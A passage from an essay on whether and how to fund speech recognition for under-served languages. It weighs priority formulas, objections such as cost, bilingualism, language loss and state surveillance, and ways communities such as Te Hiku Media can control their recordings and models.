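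The first argument concerns cooperation. Native English speakers benefit when other people learn English, but they don't share the cost. According to Nenad Stojanović's review of *Linguistic Justice for Europe and for the World*, Van Parijs would have English speakers cover about half of it. English speech recognisers similarly benefit from people who post and caption videos in English as a second language. This supports asking English-speaking countries and the companies that profit to pay more, but it doesn't help decide which languages they should fund.

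The second is unequal opportunity, since being a native English speaker is an advantage at work. Dictation and captions probably increase that advantage. Better recognisers for people's first languages are one remedy, but free English lessons, or English recognisers that handle a Nigerian accent, might do as much.

The third injustice is unequal respect. A Welsh speaker who has to switch to English to dictate a message may conclude that Welsh is second-rate, however good her English is. Van Parijs calls the remedy parity of esteem, and he would secure it by giving each language priority in its own territory. Equal respect is the strongest reason for a funder to give small languages more weight than their speaker numbers would justify. Van Parijs does not think linguistic diversity is valuable in itself, and he would protect it only as a by-product of equal respect. On his view, a language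 that no living community identifies with would have no claim to protection.

Other theorists dispute the starting point. De Schutter and Robichaud, in *Van Parijsian linguistic justice*, divide the field between those who want the state to recognise all its language groups equally and those who want everyone to converge on one shared language. People who see language mainly as a tool for reaching opportunities will tend to favour convergence and want recognisers for the shared language to work for everybody, while people who see it as a source of identity or dignity will want recognisers for the other languages too. Bauböck (2015), in *The political value of languages*, adds self-government as a third value, after communication and identity, and a recogniser's accuracy score measures at most the value for communication.

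### What the formula leaves out

Blasi and colleagues ranked languages by how much global utility could rise, without considering what the rise would cost. The example already accounts for cost. If C had no settled spelling, so that the same money raised its utility by only 0.04, B would rank above C even at t = 0. Occhini and colleagues built an index that comes closer to measuring cost. It combines 29 features of a language and its speakers, including digital infrastructure and income, to find communities that are ready for language technology but don't have it. Such an index helps funders avoid wasting money, but it tends to steer them away from the worst-off communities, which are usually the least ready.

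Money spent on one language can also help related languages; for example, Spanish recordings probably help Asturian. Khanuja and colleagues' method accounts for this by counting the gains in every language at each spending decision.

**Usefulness.** The formula treats a rise in utility from 0.40 to 0.50 as worth the same as a rise from 0.85 to 0.95. Blasi and colleagues acknowledge that real usefulness may not follow scores so neatly. Suppose instead that a recogniser is worthless below some minimum and fully useful above it:

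| Minimum useful utility | Languages the money would lift over it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | C | C at every t |
| 0.75 | B and C | B at any t above 0; a tie at t = 0 |
| 0.82 | B | B at every t |
| 0.90 | None | None |
| 0.97 | A | A at every t |

If a recogniser must reach a minimum utility to be useful, t hardly matters. If utility is 1 minus the word error rate, the 0.90 row matches the standard Diallo and colleagues suggest for transcribing meetings, and by that standard the whole budget is wasted. A funder therefore needs to know what people will use the recogniser for before debating weights.

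A recogniser must also run on the devices people own. Khanuja and colleagues give models credit for running faster on an ordinary processor and using less memory. By that measure, the fine-tuned Omnilingual model that needs 10.5 GB of memory would lose much of its advantage in African languages.

GlobalBench counts only first-language speakers, so it leaves out everyone who speaks Swahili as a second language, for example. Khanuja and colleagues count first-, second- and third-language speakers of 22 Indian languages and English. Their total is about 1.57 billion, more than the population of India, because someone who speaks both Marathi and Hindi is counted twice.

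Neither count measures how many people depend on a language. If nine in ten of C's speakers were equally comfortable in A, only 100,000 people would need a recogniser for C, and C would fall far behind B at t = 0.5. But official figures for bilingualism can overstate how comfortable people are in their other language. Birnie cites research that found fewer than 10% of people in the EU were willing or able to use online services in English, although many more know some English.

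Speaker numbers are only a rough guide to demand, and Blasi and colleagues say that their measures can't replace a study of each group's needs. One community may want captions for its elders and another a keyboard, and some community members have preferred to transcribe without a recogniser. Article 23 of the UN declaration gives Indigenous peoples the right to set their own priorities for development, but states often don't ask what speakers want. According to the Council of Europe's 2025 report, some states did not consult speakers' representatives even when reporting on how they protect the language.

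GlobalBench gives a language a utility of zero if nobody has submitted a result for it, so it ranked Mandarin, Spanish and Arabic as the three most under-served languages for machine translation, even though plenty of software translates them. The same problem affects speech recognition, where a language can look unserved because nobody has tested it, or well served because of a single flattering test.

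### What holds whatever the weighting

Raising t always shifts priority towards the larger of two languages, so a project that ranks higher at both t = 0 and t = 1 also ranks higher at every value in between. This happens whenever the larger language would also gain more from the same money. Fulani has more than twice as many speakers as Kinyarwanda, and its best word error rate is about five times as high. Unless Fulani is far more expensive to record, it should come before further work on Kinyarwanda at every value of t. Giving priority to the worst off or guaranteeing a minimum also puts Fulani first.

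Starting new languages is also better than adding more hours to old ones. In Akera and colleagues' experiment, the first 50 hours of Kinyarwanda lowered the word error rate by 32 points and the next 50 by 1.6. A second 50 hours in one language would be a better choice than a first 50 in a similar language only if the language already started had about 20 times as many speakers at t = 1, or 400 times as many at t = 0.5. At t = 0, the second 50 hours would never be the better choice.

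The case for new languages is strong even against English. Whisper's original training included 438,000 hours of English speech. If errors halve with every sixteen-fold increase in data, another 50 hours would lower a 10% error rate by about 0.0003 points. English has roughly 1.5 billion speakers, so at t = 1 those hours would do more good in any language with over about 13,000 speakers, provided it gained as much as Kinyarwanda did. If it gained only a tenth as much, the cut-off would be about 130,000. (This compares hours of transcribed speech only. Developers can improve English recognition in other ways, such as designing better models.)

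The choice of t matters most for very small languages. Suppose the same money would raise utility by 0.15 in Fulani and by 0.40 in Ikema. The Ikema project ranks higher only if t is below about 0.1. At GlobalBench's compromise of 0.4, the Fulani project still scores about 23 times as high. Compromise values of t therefore help the smallest languages much less than they appear to. The case for funding these languages depends on equal respect or on rights, and a funder who accepts it would do better to set aside a separate budget for them than to look for a value of t that suits everyone.

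## What are the objections to investing in under-served languages, and how strong are they?

Critics doubt, for several reasons, that speech recognition is worth paying for at all, however the money is divided between languages. Some of the sharpest have worked on small languages themselves.

### Better uses for the money

By the earlier estimate, 200 hours of transcribed speech in one language would cost about $70,000, if transcribers earn $5 an hour and their pay is half the total cost. A funder could instead spend that money on teachers or vaccines, or on a language with more speakers. Keren and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers consider the returns from small languages modest.

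Spending $70,000 on recordings and transcripts works out to about a fifth of a cent per speaker for Fulani, 23 cents for Basaà and $54 for Ikema. Running a service costs extra. The objection is weak for Fulani, because even a tiny benefit per person would justify the cost. Separate recordings for ten regional varieties of Fulani, if needed, would still cost only two cents per speaker. For Ikema, $54 per speaker might do more good if spent on language classes, so the case for speech recognition there rests on equal respect or rights.

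The objection that the money would do more good if spent on vaccines is harder to answer. Published studies measure error rates and sometimes transcription time, but not health or income, so nobody can say how the benefits compare. A funder who wants to save the most lives per dollar has good reason to demand a trial first.

Most companies that build recognisers face a different choice, between supporting an under-served language and doing more work on English. Occhini and colleagues argue that English already has so many strong systems that another model adds little. Companies also do not always choose languages by how many people would benefit. In May 2013 Microsoft added Klingon, a language invented for Star Trek, to its translation software, when Somali, Cantonese and Igbo still had no machine translation.

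### Speakers who also know a major language

At least half of the world's people speak more than one language. Steven Bird (2022) argues in *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios* that researchers who want to bring the same technology to every language ignore this. He distinguishes standardised languages, such as English, from local languages, which people mostly speak and rarely write, and from contact languages, which connect people from different communities. Speakers of a local language often use a contact language for trade and school and their own language at home.

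The authorities can issue a tsunami warning in English, people who speak Aboriginal English can pass it on, and some of them can interpret it into local languages. When a speaker of a local language has to report an emergency, she will often use a contact language. The software can't recognise her variety of that language, and a recogniser for her local language would not help.

Better language software would also not have fixed a message the Australian government sent to Aboriginal communities during the Covid-19 pandemic. It told people to stand apart from each other, which was little use in overcrowded houses. Bird says "stay in your family groups" would have made more sense locally.

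Bird bases much of this on years of work in a Kunwinjku-speaking Aboriginal community in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia. He often found no local interest in turning recordings into text. People wrote down just enough to retell the story. In *Multiword Expressions and the Low-Resource Scenario*, a talk from the same year, he said speech recognition had "no obvious role" there. He also quotes a Canadian researcher, Kuhn, who found that of the Indigenous communities he had spoken with, only the Inuit showed much interest in machine translation. The others were more interested in tools that encourage people to learn and use their language.

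This is a strong argument against building recognisers for small oral languages without asking their speakers, and it may apply to a great many of them. Bird (2024) counts more than 6,500 oral languages whose speakers use another language for some purposes. But he supports extending language technology to languages with a realistic prospect of a written standard, and mentions Irish and Zulu as languages whose communities want it. His argument also supports investing in contact languages such as Nigerian Pidgin, which has very few models on Hugging Face for a language of its size.

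The number of people who know no well-served language is hard to establish. Occhini and colleagues cite UNESCO's figure that 40% of the world's people lack access to education in a language they speak or understand. That 40% includes people who speak a well-served language, such as a Hindi speaker whose only school teaches in English, but the figure still suggests that schools can't be relied on to teach everyone a usable second language. In parts of Mozambique, only one woman in five understands Portuguese, the official language. People with little schooling are the least likely to know the official language and the most likely to need a voice service.

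Bilingual people can also lose out when technology works worse in one of their languages. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), a paper on Hakka, a Chinese language, proposes a sensible test for this harm. It counts only the switching that people do because the technology works worse in the language they would have preferred, since switching languages is normal and harmless in itself.

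### Waiting for better models

General models have improved so quickly that paying for recordings now can look wasteful. In *Digital Language Death*, András Kornai (2013) wrote that languages without speech recognition might well acquire it "in a hundred years". Twelve years later Meta released Omnilingual ASR, which supports more than 500 languages that no recogniser had covered before. If progress continues at a similar rate, a funder who waits could get the same result for much less.

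But Meta achieved this partly by paying for new recordings. A version of the model trained without them made about twice as many character errors in the languages they covered. Larger models alone do not seem to help much. In the Bambara test by Diallo and colleagues, the CTC version of Omnilingual had a word error rate of 72.6% with 3 billion parameters and 74.7% with 7 billion. Waiting therefore saves money only if somebody else makes the recordings in the meantime.

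Mark Suzman of the Gates Foundation told the Associated Press that he would want to build these data sets "even if AI was frozen right now", because today's tools can already use them. Occhini and colleagues add that the gap in effort is widening, with English pulling further ahead of other languages in their yearly snapshots from 2020 to 2025. This is only limited evidence of a widening gap in accuracy, since one good multilingual model could narrow that gap while the number of English models kept growing.

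Waiting has advantages. Transcribers work faster with better drafts, so an hour of speech will probably cost less to transcribe in 2030. People could record Fulani or Telugu as easily then as now, but waiting would leave tens of millions of people with poor service for several more years.

In languages whose speakers are mostly old, delay can make the recordings impossible. How often this happens is uncertain. Boissonneault and Hammarström (2026), in *What do we know about the language extinction rate?*, compared the main estimates:

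| Source | Languages no longer passed on to children | Languages lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Krauss (1992), as Crystal restated him in 2000 | 50% | 26 |
| UNESCO's atlas of endangered languages | 24% | No estimate |
| Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages | 16–17% | 9 |
| Endangered Languages Project | No estimate | 4 |

The top row is the source of the popular claim that a language dies every two weeks. In regions that he or his colleagues knew, the linguist Michael Krauss counted 624 of 1,252 languages that parents were no longer passing on. Worldwide data suggested 20% at most, but he settled on half after two other linguists guessed the same. David Crystal then spread the loss of 3,000 languages evenly over a century, which gives about one every two weeks.

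Boissonneault and Hammarström think that figure is probably too high, but they don't trust the lower ones either. Nobody can count a language that vanished before anyone listed it, and more than half of Ethnologue's speaker numbers date from before 2010. At the recorded rates, 40 to 90 languages would lose their last speakers during a ten-year wait. Roughly 1,100 to 1,600 others already have no child speakers, and most of those will have fewer and older speakers by then.

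For these languages, it makes sense to record people now and leave some of the transcription until the software improves, but only if someone fluent will still be alive to check the transcripts.

### Errors that people trust

A recogniser that produces fluent nonsense can be worse than none, particularly for people who can't hear the recording or read the transcript. Diallo and colleagues conclude that no Bambara recogniser is ready for public use.

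Poor support can also make it harder for a language to attract funding. Occhini and colleagues use the term "representation washing" for models that list many languages but serve most of them badly. A funder who sees a language on enough of these lists could easily conclude that it is already well served.

These are good reasons not to release a poor recogniser as a finished product, but investment is meant to improve accuracy. In Mali, corrections to a weak recogniser's drafts helped to train a better one. Some uses also tolerate many errors. Bird has doubts about full transcription, but he sees a use for software that finds particular words in untranscribed archives, because a person then listens to each passage it finds.

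Developers could reduce the danger by publishing an error rate for every language they list, but in 2026 OpenAI dropped the accuracy limit from its list of Whisper's languages. A developer who publishes a model openly, as Meta did, also can't stop others from putting it into a captioning app.

### One spelling for everyone

A speech recogniser has to write its output in some spelling, and whoever chooses that spelling favours some speakers over others. Kornai makes this point about spellcheckers, which impose one written standard and suppress much individual and regional variation. English went through this standardisation in the 15th century, largely through the printer William Caxton. Many other languages have not, and their speakers may not want outsiders to set a standard for them.

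Bird argues that variation within a language is natural, and is a problem only for people who want to scale up technology that assumes a standard. He also quotes an Aboriginal language centre in the Kimberley region of Australia, which reports that people there want to revive their languages through the spoken word, as the old people passed them on.

A recogniser can learn to accept many accents and dialects, and it could offer more than one spelling of a transcript, so it need not impose one standard on speech the way a spellchecker does on writing. Keren and colleagues label some languages by variety as well as by script. When speakers of Ladin, a language of the Italian Alps, disputed the usual classification, the team added names that the community supported. *The Faetar Benchmark* (2024) tests recognisers on a minority language of southern Italy, partly to encourage work on languages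 that have no consistent spelling.

Treating each variety of a language separately leaves less data for each. Online Bambara mixes older and newer spellings, and Diallo and colleagues warn that a model trained on one spelling may struggle with another. Merging varieties would probably make a recogniser more accurate overall but serve some speakers less well. Nobody seems to have measured whether speech recognition changes how people write or talk. Without a recogniser for their own language, though, many people would dictate in French or Italian, which would do even less for their dialect.

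### Easier to monitor

An intelligence agency can make little use of recorded calls if hardly anyone there understands the language, which gives the speakers some protection from surveillance. Speech recognition removes that protection, and the US government has paid for it to make such recordings usable.

IARPA's *Babel* describes a programme that the US intelligence services' research agency opened to bidders in 2011. It aimed to build a speech recogniser for any new language within one week, so that analysts could search massive amounts of recorded speech. Harper explained in *Data Resources to Support the Babel Program* that the agencies acquired thousands of hours of speech in languages of "emerging importance", which few analysts understood and no software could handle.

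Harper planned to cover 26 languages, starting with Cantonese, Turkish, Pashto and Tagalog. For each language, about 2,000 people would sign consent forms and talk on the phone, first to an automated system and then to a friend. The intelligence services' own civil liberties office reviewed the plan and found no problems. IARPA gave researchers 40 to 80 hours of transcribed speech per language.

Civilian researchers have since used the same recordings. The US standards agency reused them in public competitions in 2020 and 2021, according to *The Faetar Benchmark*, and Meta licensed 17 of the language sets to train Omnilingual ASR. Data collected for surveillance now helps produce captions and dictation, and the reverse could happen just as easily. *End-to-End Speech Recognition and Disfluency Removal with Acoustic Language Model Pretraining* (2023) warns that models for under-represented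 languages can serve interests opposed to those of the people they are supposed to help.

Surveillance also works despite errors that would ruin captions. Babel's minimum target for keyword search was 0.3, on a scale where a perfect search scores 1. An analyst only needs enough correct hits to decide which calls to listen to. A community could therefore become easier to monitor years before it gets usable captions.

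A state that already represses a language's speakers can use such tools against them, and China is an example. *The party's AI* (2025), from the Australian think tank ASPI, describes state-funded work on systems to monitor text, audio and video in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. A national laboratory founded in 2023 at Minzu University in Beijing is working towards what it calls a "public-opinion prevention and control platform", and also aims to monitor speakers of these languages abroad.

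ASPI acknowledges that its evidence is partial. Most of it consists of research goals, funding notices and official statements, which show what the state wants more clearly than what its software can do.

Human Rights Watch's *China Voice Biometric Collection Threatens Privacy* (2017) documents Chinese police collecting voice samples, including from Uyghur migrants in Zhengzhou and from passport applicants in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region. The samples were mainly for speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking and doesn't require software that understands the language. But iFlytek, which supplied the police, also advertised keyword spotting for "public security" and said it could build systems for Tibetan and Uyghur.

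One reply is that a lack of investment does not protect people from a determined state. Chinese companies had little commercial reason to serve 12 million Uyghurs or 6 million Tibetans, and ASPI found that the companies' large language models handled these languages poorly. The state responded by funding its own systems, so speakers got the surveillance before they got good consumer products.

This reply works for rich and determined governments. A poorer one might never pay for a recogniser in a minority's language, but a free, open model would give its police one they couldn't have built. Many Fulani speakers live in countries with armed conflicts, such as Mali, and an army that can search phone calls by keyword could be a danger to them. Software that runs entirely on the owner's phone would keep people's dictation private, but it would not protect those whose calls the state already records.

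This is a serious argument against releasing a recogniser where speakers have reason to fear their government, and developers should be willing to accept a community's refusal. How a community could enforce that refusal depends on who controls the recordings and the models.

### Kornai's case that it is too late

Kornai argued in 2013 that more than 95% of languages had already lost the chance to come into use online. He gathered data on more than 8,000 languages, picked clear examples of digitally living and dead ones, and trained statistical classifiers to sort the rest. The most useful predictors were whether parents still passed the language on, the quality of its Wikipedia and its number of native speakers.

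Kornai's classifiers labelled over 96% of languages digitally dead. About 170 languages were established online or getting there, and another 140 were borderline. Kornai wrote that "the deed is already done" and that no clever policy could avoid it. He measured conservation work by the number of online texts in an international catalogue of language archives, and this number hardly helped to predict which languages were alive online.

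Two of Kornai's examples show that neither a large number of speakers nor state support is enough to establish a language online. Mandinka, in West Africa, had 1.35 million speakers and was not endangered, but under 1% could read it, and its trial Wikipedia had attracted no native speakers. Nynorsk is one of Norway's two official written standards. About one Norwegian in eight used it, but he found only 26 million words of it on Norwegian websites, compared with 1.6 billion in the other standard, Bokmål.

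Kornai's data show which languages people wrote online in 2013, but not what would have happened if somebody had invested in the others. He also left out mobile phone use, for lack of data, and didn't survey speech recognition software. Talking on the phone in Mandinka all day would not have counted in his figures, though voice services are meant for people who do that. Keren and colleagues cite Kornai when they say that a lack of speech technology speeds up the shift to dominant languages, but he did not test that.

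The evidence since 2013 is mixed. More than 170 new language communities have joined Common Voice with help from a Meta-supported fund, which suggests that many speakers do want their languages online. But *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) concludes that having digital tools for a language does not ensure that people use it. A writing system does not ensure this either. Rashid notes that Chak, Koda, Kol and Pangkhua, in Bangladesh, all have established writing systems and are still endangered.

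*Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (2024) identifies 54 languages with between 10,000 and 100,000 speakers, such as Cree and Tikuna, that have enough writing and enough people online for digital tools to help. For languages closer to disappearing, it argues that technology will probably be more useful for documentation. These are judgements, and no trial has yet shown that speech recognition makes parents more likely to speak a language to their children.

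Kornai is probably right that software won't save a language that parents have stopped passing on. By Boissonneault and Hammarström's figures, parents have stopped passing on 16% to 24% of the world's languages. At least some children still learn each of the others at home, and their families could use captions and dictation whether or not these affect the language's survival.

### Whether to invest, and how

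Surveillance is the strongest reason not to build a recogniser, and it applies where speakers fear their government and don't want the software. Bird's argument is also a reason not to build one in communities that manage well with a contact language and haven't asked for anything else. Cost can rule out the smallest languages for a funder who cares only about benefit per dollar. All these objections are weak for Telugu, a very large language with an established written standard.

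The other objections affect how to invest. General models are improving quickly, which is a reason to record elderly speakers first and put off some of the transcription. People may trust inaccurate output, which is a reason to publish error rates and hold back captions that a deaf viewer can't check. Speakers should settle disputes over spelling before anyone transcribes the first hour, because changing the spelling later means correcting every transcript. Kornai's argument is a reason to judge a project by whether people use the recogniser, not by a promise to save the language.

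## Who should control the recordings and the models?

A community needs some control over the recordings or the model to refuse a recogniser or get one on its own terms. Usually a company or a university holds both, and the speakers have signed a consent form. Critics call this extraction, meaning that outsiders collect speech, build products or careers on it and return little to the speakers.

### Bird's charge of extraction

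Steven Bird, who doubts that small oral languages need transcription, also criticises how outsiders collect speech. In *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020), he writes that he himself had long put capturing data ahead of Indigenous people's right to decide for themselves.

Bird gives the example of a speech scientist who asked a linguist for recordings of sentences in a little-studied language, with translations. The scientist wanted to see what software could discover unaided, so he did not need to use the linguist's transcripts or dictionary or to meet any speakers. Bird says such work shuts out the people who know most about the language.

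Bird argues more broadly that this repeats the causes of language loss. Australian governments denigrated Aboriginal languages, and children were punished for speaking them. Outsiders who arrive with their own goals and leave with the recordings again take decisions away from the speakers, and their software does not address the injustices behind the decline. Bird adds that technologists justify their work by saying it helps languages survive but don't systematically test whether it does.

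The last point is hard to dispute, but the rest applies to some projects more than others. Meta paid the speakers it recorded for Omnilingual ASR and published the results, which is more than the scientist in Bird's example offered. However, Meta chose the purpose, the questions and the format.

Bird wants outsiders to build relationships first, let the community set the goals and respect its authority over its data. He would judge a project by how much of the money goes to Indigenous participants, which products reach them and whether they can maintain those products afterwards. He also warns that no community is unanimous, so a well-meaning outsider can end up siding with one clan or gatekeeper.

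Bird (2024), in *Must NLP be Extractive?*, describes a collection made in this way at Kabulwarnamyo, an Aboriginal settlement of about 50 people in northern Australia. Visitors there already got guided tours. Bird asked eight people to give him the tour in Kunwinjku while he recorded. Each tour followed the same route of 18 stops, which a senior elder had approved. Before each one, he explained why he was recording and who would hear it. He asked the guide not to reveal secret knowledge, offered the standard rate for cultural work and said that the guide could stop at any time. One man asked to do his tour again, and did.

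The recordings total an hour and 41 minutes. Newcomers play them on their phones at each stop to learn the language and the place. Bird keeps the collection private because he saw no other way to be sure how people would use it, and without that assurance he could not ask for informed consent.

He concedes that the method doesn't scale, and an hour and 41 minutes is far too little to train a good recogniser. His approach works for a community that wants its children and visitors to learn from its elders, but it has little to offer one that wants captions or dictation while keeping control of its recordings.

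### How Te Hiku Media built a Māori recogniser

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand's Far North, wanted to control both the recordings and the models. Five tribes own it, and it has been on the air since 1990. Its paper *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* describes how staff recorded important community meetings and interviews with elders, then digitised thousands of hours of old audio. In 2017 they began transcribing some of the interviews by hand, but the work was so slow that they decided to teach a computer to do it.

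The elders' voices were not enough to train a recogniser, so Te Hiku appealed to the public. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, more than 2,500 people signed up within ten days and read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of speech, or about seven minutes each. Te Hiku credits its success in gathering speech to the trust it had built as a tribal radio station, which an outside company would struggle to match.

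Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, report that the recogniser's word error rate later fell from 27% to 10%. Over the same period, Te Hiku changed the model's design and increased its training data from about 400 hours to 5,000. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) gives more recent figures of 92% accuracy in Māori and 82% in speech that mixes Māori and English. If accuracy here means 100% minus the word error rate, the error rate for mixed speech is more than twice as high. All the figures come from Te Hiku, which built its own test set.

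Leoni and colleagues, who all work at Te Hiku, also describe a version of their model that they held back. It had a lower error rate than the one before, but it no longer handled a local pronunciation correctly. Many native speakers in the Far North say "hakarongo" for "whakarongo" (to listen), and earlier versions had always written the standard spelling. The new one turned "whakamua" (forward) into "haka mua", which is gibberish.

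The language specialists on the team refused to release the model. The engineers suspected that the fault came from 930 hours of English they had added, in which an "h" sound is nearly always written "h". They added about 90 hours of Māori speech with plenty of regional variation and over 500 hours of synthetic mixed-language speech, which fixed the fault and lowered the error rate further. A developer who looked only at the error rate would probably have released the faulty version.

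### Why Te Hiku doesn't release its data

Te Hiku Media gives several reasons for keeping control of its data. People have long taken Indigenous knowledge without consent, payment or credit. People can also sign away rights by uploading recordings to a free platform. In 2021, Te Hiku read Google's terms as allowing the company to make derivative works from uploaded content, which might include training a model and selling access to it. Most Indigenous people also lack the money and computers to benefit from open data, so others would profit first. Te Hiku argues that "simply open sourcing our data and knowledge" would allow a new, digital colonisation of Māori.

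Te Hiku uses a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Under this licence, Te Hiku looks after the recordings and the tools made from them but does not claim to own them, and any benefit must go back to the people the recordings came from. Te Hiku doesn't want to lock the recordings away, because hiding knowledge from its own people would stop them passing it on.

In practice, the controls apply mainly to the software service through which other developers use Te Hiku's tools. Kukutai (2024) reports in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that anyone who wants access must sign a legally binding agreement. Users may not use the service to conduct surveillance or tracking, build their own collections of Māori text or speech, or mine Māori data. Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, people who send in recordings for processing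 remain the guardians of those recordings and decide whether Te Hiku may use them to improve the service.

The agreement binds only those who sign it, so it can't stop other companies from training on Māori speech they find online. Te Hiku has called OpenAI's Whisper a case study in colonisation. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy. She concludes that Māori communities may be the best defence against misuse.

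The licence also gives Te Hiku wide discretion, since applicants' intentions must fit Māori customs and values and Te Hiku judges whether they do. That may be reasonable because Te Hiku answers to five tribes, but it would be harder to justify if the organisation were accountable to nobody.

Others have taken up the idea. A New Zealand government lab uses the licence by default for cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. Te Hiku's agreement with the national broadcaster, RNZ, prohibits rebroadcasting or reusing the recordings involved except as agreed.

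Te Hiku is still building on its recogniser. *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika*, a page from New Zealand's business and science ministry (MBIE), describes a funded project to use Te Hiku's transcription of Māori and English in climate research. But the main grant behind Te Hiku's language technology began in 2020 and lasts seven years, so it must be nearly over. Scoop's *Te Hiku Media Launch 'Rongo' To Support The Correct Pronunciation* reports that the grant is worth $13 million.

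In June 2026, *Digital Colonisation 2.0* (Husband, 2026) reported warnings from Māori experts that AI could become a new form of colonisation without stronger protections. About a week later, *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy* (Tukaki, 2026) reported that the Māori Language Commission had worked with Google to improve how its maps pronounce Māori place names. The two positions are compatible, because a community can work with a company without giving it unrestricted use of the community's recordings.

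### The case for open release

Meta took nearly the opposite approach with Omnilingual ASR. It released the models under the Apache 2.0 licence and its new recordings under a Creative Commons licence that requires only credit. Anyone may copy, change or sell them, and neither licence allows Meta or the speakers to rule out particular uses, such as surveillance.

Open release has large benefits for under-served languages. Adjovi and colleagues could build their Fongbe recogniser from a few hours of speech because Meta had published an earlier model. It also lets outsiders check a developer's claims, as Diallo and colleagues did when they ran Omnilingual on Bambara. Outsiders can't easily do the same with Te Hiku's recogniser.

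Recordings in one language can also help with related languages, and Māori is closely related to Tahitian and Hawaiian. If every community kept its recordings to itself, each would have less to start with. Te Hiku's Papa Reo project partly addresses this problem. According to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*, it aims to let smaller Indigenous communities build their own tools, but on a platform that Te Hiku runs.

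Te Hiku itself depends on open-source tools. It built its first recogniser with Mozilla's software and later moved to NVIDIA's toolkit. In *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, a set of workshop slides, Te Hiku's technology chief, Mahelona (2022), advised communities to embrace open software and hardware while keeping their data off "free" platforms. This advice is consistent, because the makers of a general tool lose little by sharing it, whereas recordings of elders can contain family histories and sacred knowledge.

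The coalition formed in September 2026 leans towards openness. The Gates Foundation and the other signatories want "non-proprietary data open to every builder", collected with consent, and they want value to return to communities through local ownership. These aims conflict when a community wants to share its recordings with only some builders. The signatories also promise to protect data sovereignty, but they don't explain which aim would take priority.

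For a language such as Fulani, open release is probably the better default. Its speakers live in many countries, and no body like Te Hiku could agree to terms on behalf of all of them. A restrictive licence would mostly give power to whichever organisation held the recordings. The risk of surveillance is the main reason to make an exception. A small community with an institution that its members trust has a much stronger case for controlling its recordings and models.

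### Arrangements in between

Mozilla Data Collective, a data-sharing platform and one of the coalition's signatories, aims to help communities upload collections under conditions set by the community rather than the platform. Its chief executive, E.M. Lewis-Jong, told the Associated Press that the "original sin" of many AI tools was training on language data scraped from the internet, ABC News reported.

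Labels are a weaker tool. Local Contexts, an organisation that began in the United States, provides digital labels that communities can attach to material in public archives to state who it belongs to and how others should use it. Kukutai gives the example of the Passamaquoddy, a people of north-eastern North America, whose labels accompany wax-cylinder recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress. The labels have no legal force, so they help only with institutions that want to do the right thing.

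| Arrangement | Can the community refuse a user? | Can it charge? | Can it withdraw the recordings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open licence | No | Hardly, since anyone with a copy can give it away | It can stop offering them, but existing copies stay licensed |
| Mozilla Data Collective | Depends on the terms it sets | Depends on the terms it sets | Probably only from future users |
| Local Contexts labels | It can object but not enforce | It can signal interest in a commercial deal | No |
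| Te Hiku's signed agreement | Yes | It could make payment a condition of access | Yes, since users get a service and not the recordings |
| Private collection, as at Kabulwarnamyo | Yes | Not its purpose | Yes, as long as no copies have left |

### Taking a recording back out of a model

Deleting a recording from a collection is easy. Removing its effect from a trained model is much harder, because the model doesn't store the recording in any one place. Training works through the clips in small batches and adjusts the weights after each one:

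new weights = old weights − step size × slope of the error on this batch

The slope shows how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and the program calculates it from the current weights. If a speaker's clip is in batch 100, it changes the weights a little, which slightly changes the slopes for batch 101 and every batch after it. Subtracting the adjustment from batch 100 at the end would leave these later effects in place, so the only way to remove the clip's influence exactly is to train again without it.

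Retraining without a speaker's clips is affordable for a small model fine-tuned on one language, but very expensive for a model pre-trained on millions of hours. Researchers are working on cheaper, approximate methods, known as machine unlearning, but it is hard to prove that these remove every trace of the clips. The speaker can't check either, since the model's transcripts will look much the same with or without them.

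Removing somebody's speech from a model is even harder once the developer has published it, because others have downloaded and fine-tuned it and nobody can recall those versions. Other models can also learn from its transcripts. Whisper large-v3 learned from transcripts produced by large-v2, so removing somebody's speech from large-v2 would not change what large-v3 learned from them.

Design choices can make withdrawal more practical. Te Hiku can leave a recording out when it trains its next version, and because most users reach the recogniser through its servers, replacing the model there replaces it for all of them. The drawback is that these users depend on Te Hiku's servers and an internet connection. In a model like Meta's MMS, where each language has its own small adapter, deleting the adapter would remove most of what the model learned from that language's transcripts.

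### Pay, consent and recognisable voices

The people who recorded a 200-hour collection at the Kenyan rate of $16 per hour would together receive $3,200, less than 5% of the $70,000 that the whole project might cost. The rate may be fair for an hour of talking, but it gives speakers no share of what a company later earns. A share would be hard to calculate, since one speaker's hour contributes almost nothing to a large model. A payment to a community organisation, or free use of the product, would be much simpler.

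Consent from each speaker may also not be enough. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* quotes a Māori interviewee, Shedlock, who calls the idea that an individual can own data a very Pākehā (European New Zealander) one, because information about a family or tribe belongs to many people. An elder who records a family's history, for example, also shares information about its other members. But giving the group a veto could stop a willing speaker from contributing. Asking both the speaker and the group seems sensible for recordings of stories and ceremonies, but excessive for somebody describing a picture of a market.

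People who consent to an open licence agree to uses that nobody can list in advance. The people whose phone calls the Babel programme recorded could hardly have foreseen that Meta would train a public speech recogniser on some of those calls.

A voice also identifies the speaker. Removing names protects an English speaker fairly well against casual listeners, but does little in a language as small as Ikema, where many speakers would recognise the man whose voice makes up much of the transcribed corpus. Software can match voices too, which is why Chinese police collected voice samples.

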